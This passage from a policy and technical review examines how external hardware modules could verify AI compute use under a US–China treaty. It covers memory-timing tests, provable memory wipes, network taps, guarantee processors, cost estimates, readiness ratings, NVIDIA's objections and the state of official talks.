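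The host could pause the hidden job during the puzzle, but the job's data would still take up memory, which the memory test helps to detect. At the transfer speeds Petrie and Aarne give for an H100, reading 30 gigabytes would take at least 10 milliseconds from the GPU's own memory, 33 milliseconds from a neighbouring GPU over NVLink and 234 milliseconds over PCIe. A neighbouring GPU's memory is the most promising hiding place, so the verifier should test every GPU in a group at the same time.

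In the experiments, delays could reveal meaningful patterns of GPU use, but the researchers present the tests as rough indicators and don't expect them to resist every attack. The search puzzle also uses a lot of power. The method depends less on firmware than a counter does, because the verifier keeps the clock and checks the answer. But the host could still cheat by passing the puzzle to a faster, undeclared chip.

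Cankaya describes a similar test for whole servers. A server reads from its own ordinary memory in about 70–200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1–2 microseconds. He estimates that, on a carefully tuned connection, this delay is about ten times the normal variation in timing. To his knowledge, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can tell two servers' memories apart by timing.

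### Wiping everything the host might have kept

The method for wiping a discarded module's memory could also destroy a secret model in a working cluster. Amodo has experimented with this on a tray of H200s, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*.

Sending in enough random data would be slow, because a whole rack can hold about 500 terabytes, which would take nearly three hours to send at 400 gigabits a second. Amodo has the machine generate the data itself:

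1. The verifier sends a short random seed.
2. The machine uses it to calculate a network of hashes, most of which depend on earlier ones, and fills its memory with selected hashes.
3. The verifier asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for each answer.
4. If the machine has kept something else in one of those locations, it has to recalculate the missing hash and answers too late.

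All the memory has to be full at once, or the host could move its secret from one device to another during the wipe.

The test is secure only if a cheater can't rebuild a missing hash in time. If the machine calculates r hashes a second, the time limit is t, and a missing hash takes at least γ calculations to rebuild, the condition is

r × t < γ.

Amodo's main processor calculated 40.9 million hashes a second. It could therefore calculate 40,900 within the assumed limit of one millisecond, so the team set γ at 65,536. A hidden processor 1.6 times as fast could beat this. But samdorey considers one millisecond a safe overestimate of the time an honest machine needs. If the verifier could reduce the limit to ten microseconds, a cheater would need a processor about 160 times as fast as Amodo's.

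Wiping 130 gibibytes of memory as a single network of hashes would have taken about 61 hours, because the machine has to calculate and discard about 2,000 hashes for each one it keeps. Dividing the memory into smaller sections made the wipe much faster. Based on the H200 tests, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of a tray in NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes.

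Disks are much slower to wipe. One drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged only about 160 mebibytes a second, and filling its one terabyte took about an hour and 35 minutes. A GB200 tray with 15 terabytes of disk could therefore take over 24 hours. Wiping several drives in parallel might be faster, but Amodo has not yet tested it.

How often the verifier might need a wipe depends on how long a secret training run would take. If the host diverts a tenth of 10,000 accelerators and runs them at 40% utilisation, it will reach 10^24 operations in about 29 days, so a wipe every two weeks would destroy the unfinished model. Wiping only the working memory would take up about 0.2% of the operating time, but wiping the disks as well would take up about 7%. Keeping the disks outside the boundary would be better, since a tap there could record everything the accelerators save and reload.

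A wipe can't erase all of a machine's memory, because the machine needs drivers and a basic operating system to run it. samdorey expects to reduce the leftover memory to less than one gibibyte per machine. That is too small for a leading model, but 1,000 machines could together hold about a terabyte. The verifier would therefore need to know what the leftover memory contained, and that again depends partly on firmware. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

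Research on software methods for proving that a device has erased its memory is at an early stage. The first experimental study, *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025), covered methods meant for cheap internet-connected devices, which are far simpler than a rack of GPUs.

### Accuracy, confidentiality and availability

These tests can replace much of the trust placed in the vendor's account of what its chips did, but they do far less to protect a host from its own chips. The verifier needs accurate evidence, while the host needs chips that don't leak its secrets (confidentiality) and that keep working (availability).

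The host's choice of chips affects which side has more to fear from the vendor. If the United States runs NVIDIA chips, China has to consider whether NVIDIA might help the US government falsify evidence. If China runs NVIDIA chips, it has more reason to worry that NVIDIA might help the United States spy on the chips or shut them down. If China runs Huawei chips, the United States has more reason than China to doubt the evidence.

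External modules help most with accuracy, but the verifier still has to rely on the chip's firmware for exact operation counts and for some of its assurance that nothing else ran.

**Confidentiality** is harder to protect because the accelerator needs readable data. An external module can't stop the firmware from copying a model or an encryption key inside the chip, but it can make the copy difficult to send out. The active warden that stops a host from hiding messages in packet headers would also hinder vendor firmware that tried the same method, and an exact rerun would expose a chip that altered its outputs to carry stolen weights. An encryption key is short enough that it could still leak through the small channels that remain.

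Isolating the network also cuts the chip's contact with the vendor. Attestation normally uses NVIDIA's online services, but Petrie and Aarne note that the company supports checks on disconnected systems with a locally stored table of keys. The host would then have to bring in updates by hand, so both sides could inspect them. Refusing every update would leave known security flaws unpatched, and only the vendor could sign a fix.

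Availability gets the least protection. Isolation stops the vendor from sending a shutdown command over the internet, but not from hiding a timer in the chip or a trigger that responds to particular data. A research cluster with no outside users could admit only data that the host had checked, but a public chatbot has to accept questions from strangers, any of which could contain the trigger. If the trigger worked, an interlock or tap might record when the chips stopped but couldn't restart them.

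## Cost, timing and whose cooperation each design needs

A design that relies very little on the vendor's firmware still won't help a treaty if nobody can install it in time. The table compares five options, and almost all its figures are estimates or targets from the people who proposed the designs.

| Design | Time to deploy | Added cost | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor attestation | Available now, but weak against a state | Little new hardware | The vendor and the host |
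| Guarantee processor built into the accelerator | 3.7–7.9 years | Perhaps 5% of the accelerator's cost, or 10% with two processors | Every leading accelerator vendor |
| Retrofitted guarantee processor | 2–4 years if it fits easily | Perhaps the same | Data centre operators, makers of the replaced parts, and sometimes the accelerator vendor |
| Boundary taps | Weeks or months (a target) | About 0.01% of the data centre's cost for the taps alone | The host and the verifier |
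| Tamper-evident enclosure | 1–3 years | 2–10 person-years of development, plus materials | The host, the verifier and the data centre operator |

Petrie and Aarne suggest that states could use vendor attestation as a stopgap while engineers develop hardware that both sides trust more. The software they describe records the code and data behind a training run and signs the record with keys held in the server's processor and GPU. They suggest backing up these records with tamper evidence, extra sensors and intelligence work. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on such software in 2025.

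### Waiting for new chips to replace old ones

The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for an integrated guarantee processor is the sum of two periods:

- **Design:** 1 to 4 years for vendors to add the processor to all leading accelerators.
- **Replacement:** 2.7 to 3.9 years from launch until the older chips are no longer useful for frontier AI development.

Petrie and Aarne call the design period a rough estimate. NVIDIA doesn't publish its schedules, though some sources say a major change takes three years. The replacement period is based on a finding by the research institute Epoch AI that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, the chips in use at launch would provide about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If growth slowed, their share would fall more slowly. A treaty would need another way to monitor these chips, since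 4% of the world's AI computing power is still a lot.

The finish date depends on when the vendors begin work. If they began in December 2026, they would finish between about August 2030 and late 2034.

Samar Ansari reaches a similar figure in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, using an earlier estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, which Ansari gives as "6 to 8+ years". Ansari also warns that states can require changes to chips only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and that this leverage could erode by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view. A project started now would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034, too late for the earlier date but in time for the later one.

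Petrie and Aarne wanted guarantee processors ready for large-scale use by 2027, so that companies could include them in the huge data centres planned for 2025–2030. That date is no longer realistic for integrated processors.

### What a retrofit would take

A retrofit avoids the wait for new chips. Petrie and Aarne think an outside team could develop one for between $10 million and $100 million, and they estimate the labour for each part:

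| Part | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a study of existing network cards | 12–44 |
| Declared compute graph and its checks | About 24 |
| Software that checks the graph against the rules | 4–14 or more |

The total is between 42 and 92 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts and testing the result. A $10 million budget would provide about $240,000 for each of 42 person-years, which leaves little for manufacturing test chips. The lower figure therefore looks optimistic.

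The main uncertainty is how easily the parts would fit into modern servers. If they fit badly, the states would have to wait for accelerator vendors to include them in new products.

The choice of part also determines who has to help. Replacing a network card would require more involvement from operators than replacing a management module. Firmware updates for an existing card need its maker's signature, so updating ConnectX cards would require NVIDIA's cooperation.

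Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate cost increases of 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support. For a data centre that cost $9.3 billion, these increases come to $93–186 million, $465 million and $1.86 billion respectively. Security hardware at 5% of the accelerator's cost would therefore be just about acceptable under ordinary regulation. Using two processors from rival blocs would double that cost and probably require backing from senior politicians.

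### What boundary taps would cost

Cankaya wants a system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, because he expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on price. He also wants deployment to take weeks or months and to use parts that manufacturers already produce.

The taps themselves should easily meet the cost target. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates their cost for a site with 200,000 GPUs as follows:

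1. A group of 256 GPUs produces about 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes each, that is 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, a second.
2. The site has just under 800 such groups, which together send about 600 gigabits a second.
3. To allow for other traffic, he multiplies this by 100, to 60 terabits a second.
4. Handling that much traffic takes about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000.
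5. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost about $9.3 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, so the taps would add about 0.01%.

Taps inside the data centre would cost more because those links carry far more data. Cankaya estimates 0.3–0.5% of the site's cost for tapping links to storage, and 0.2–1.5% for optical links between accelerators. Copper links inside a rack are harder still to tap, and would take at least a year of preparation. They would also require help from the companies that make the signal boosters or the switches, and NVIDIA makes the switches in its own racks.

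The taps are also only a small part of the system. Combining them with the estimates for storage, audits and shielding gives a rough total for the same site:

| Item | Share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|
| Boundary taps | 0.01% |
| Disks for one year of traffic | About 0.5% |
| Three sets of 200 audit GPUs, enough to rerun 0.1% of jobs | About 0.3% |
| Shielding and sensors | 0.1–0.5% |
| Taps inside the data centre, if needed | 0.5–2% |

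The total cost is about 0.9–1.3% without the internal taps and 1.4–3.3% with them. This is within the 10% target but probably above the 1% ideal. The total excludes guards, inspectors, engineers' wages and the custom circuits for the active warden.

Breakdowns could cost more than the taps. In Cankaya's example, a group of 256 GPUs earns $100,000 a day. At that rate, the whole site would earn about $78 million a day, and an hour without its outside connections would cost over $3 million, more than three times the price of the tap hardware. So paying for spare taps would make sense.

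Software could matter even more. Early batch-invariant software reduced throughput by 20%, which on this site would equal the loss of 40,000 GPUs. Cankaya achieved exact reruns without such software. That result is among the few affecting cost that were measured, though it covers only inference.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the wages. The demonstration could consist of one AI server, one gateway and one server for checking. Five engineers working for six months would be 2.5 person-years, compared with at least 42 for the retrofitted guarantee processor. But a finished device would take much more work than a demonstration, so this comparison understates the work the gateway needs. Cankaya's target of weeks or months seems realistic for installing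 taps that engineers have already designed and tested, but nobody has yet built the full-speed warden or worked out how to install the audit facility securely.

### What the 2026 reviews rate as ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale adapted from the technology readiness levels that engineers use. These are the ratings most relevant to external modules:

| Rating | Mechanisms | Main reason |
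|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Inspections; rough power monitoring | Inspections need no new technology, and sites already meter their power |
| Near-term | Attestation based on commercial chips | It builds on products already on sale |
| Needs research and development | Attestation that can resist a state; flexHEG; off-switches | Nobody has built full versions and tested them against physical attack |
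| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several parties' approval | There is no prototype or settled way to manage the keys |

The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of published work and don't account for cost. Ansari also rates workload classification as deployable, but only where the host cooperates, because nobody had systematically tested it against disguised workloads. Such testing has begun this year, including Kimpson's November measurements on an H200.

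Ansari's list has no separate entry for network taps. Ordinary taps would surely count as deployable, since stock exchanges use them. The complete gateway has no working prototype, so it would still be rated as needing research and development.

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, followed in July and considered whole problems instead of individual devices. They think states could already control known accelerators, because inspectors could cut a building's power if monitoring failed. They expect better monitoring to make an agreement more attractive, because it would let permitted work continue. They also think states could track new chips, because only a handful of companies make the essential parts.

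Finding hidden data centres is much harder. The distinctive cooling equipment visible in satellite images is common only at sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller data centres start to look like ordinary commercial buildings. If each accelerator can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, 10,000 hidden accelerators without modules to record their work could reach the strict training limit of 10^24 operations in about three days, and 1,000 could reach it in a month.

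Koopmanschap and Barten's favourable view of known accelerators covers only the technology. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Harack and colleagues are also fairly optimistic. They think states that made a serious effort could verify rules for data centres within a few years, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions.

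### Whether NVIDIA's objection covers external modules

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, David Reber explains why NVIDIA opposes building remote controls into its chips. He argues that hackers and hostile states would try to take over any such control, and that a single flaw could then disable systems everywhere. His main example is the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip introduced in 1993 that had a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access made users distrust it. Reber also thinks kill switches would damage trust in American technology, but he accepts monitoring software that customers know about and control.

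Reber doesn't discuss modules that other companies build, and his reasons apply to some of them much more than others. A network tap that only records traffic can't disable anything, and the host has agreed to it and can inspect it. But an interlock that blocks an accelerator's data when a licence expires is a kill switch in practice, even though it sits outside the chip. His warning about a single point of failure applies just as strongly to the interlock, and it also applies to an enclosure that destroys the accelerator.

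Boundary taps don't require NVIDIA's permission, but the company would have to help with reading encrypted traffic between GPUs, tapping the copper links in its racks or building a guarantee processor into its chips. It could refuse that help without taking a position on the treaty.

### Verification as a way to sell more chips

An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP) describes a commercial reason for chipmakers to cooperate. If a chip could prove where it was and what it was doing, governments might allow companies to sell it in more countries. The essay compares this to the odometer, which helped the used-car market by letting sellers prove how far a car had travelled. Petrie and colleagues likewise expect that US export controls and companies' wish to protect their models will drive much of the early development.

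IFP doesn't expect the market to build the technology by itself, because no company has the right mix of skills, money and incentives. It proposes a three-year public programme, costing around $30 million, to produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then turn the prototype into a product.

IFP's design includes an enclosure that disables the chip after tampering, which is the kind of control NVIDIA rejects. IFP and NVIDIA also disagree about what foreign buyers would want. A buyer otherwise shut out by export rules might accept a monitored chip, but one that could buy Huawei's chips instead might not. A module that only reports would be easier to sell than one that can shut the chip down, but would offer less protection against a buyer that ignored the rules.

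### Funding, pilots and official talks

Governments have funded some of the early work. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the 2025 flexHEG reports, and a government-funded team is attacking verification methods at Lucid Computing's test site. But the roughly $4 million reported for flexHEG in late 2024 is far below IFP's proposed budget. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo wants companies and governments to say which claims they most need to verify, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

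No state has adopted a jointly built governance module. The existing work consists of designs, laboratory tests and pilots.

Researchers in both countries are interested in the wider problem of verification. On 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, published a joint paper on three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. External modules would presumably belong mainly to the third. The group hopes verification will help the two countries cooperate on risks that cross borders, but says that progress will also require work with public authorities and industry. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and points out that cryptography can already prove some facts to outsiders without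 revealing a model's weights or data. This is close to what the tap designers want, though it doesn't amount to support for foreign hardware in Chinese data centres.

Official talks have moved more slowly. China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. When Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the talks had not begun and the United States had made no matching announcement. The article warns that competition over AI hardware, military uses and economic advantage could leave any discussion of safety open to suspicion about access and verification. Boundary taps need the fewest companies to cooperate, but they still need these two governments to allow each other's equipment into their data centres.
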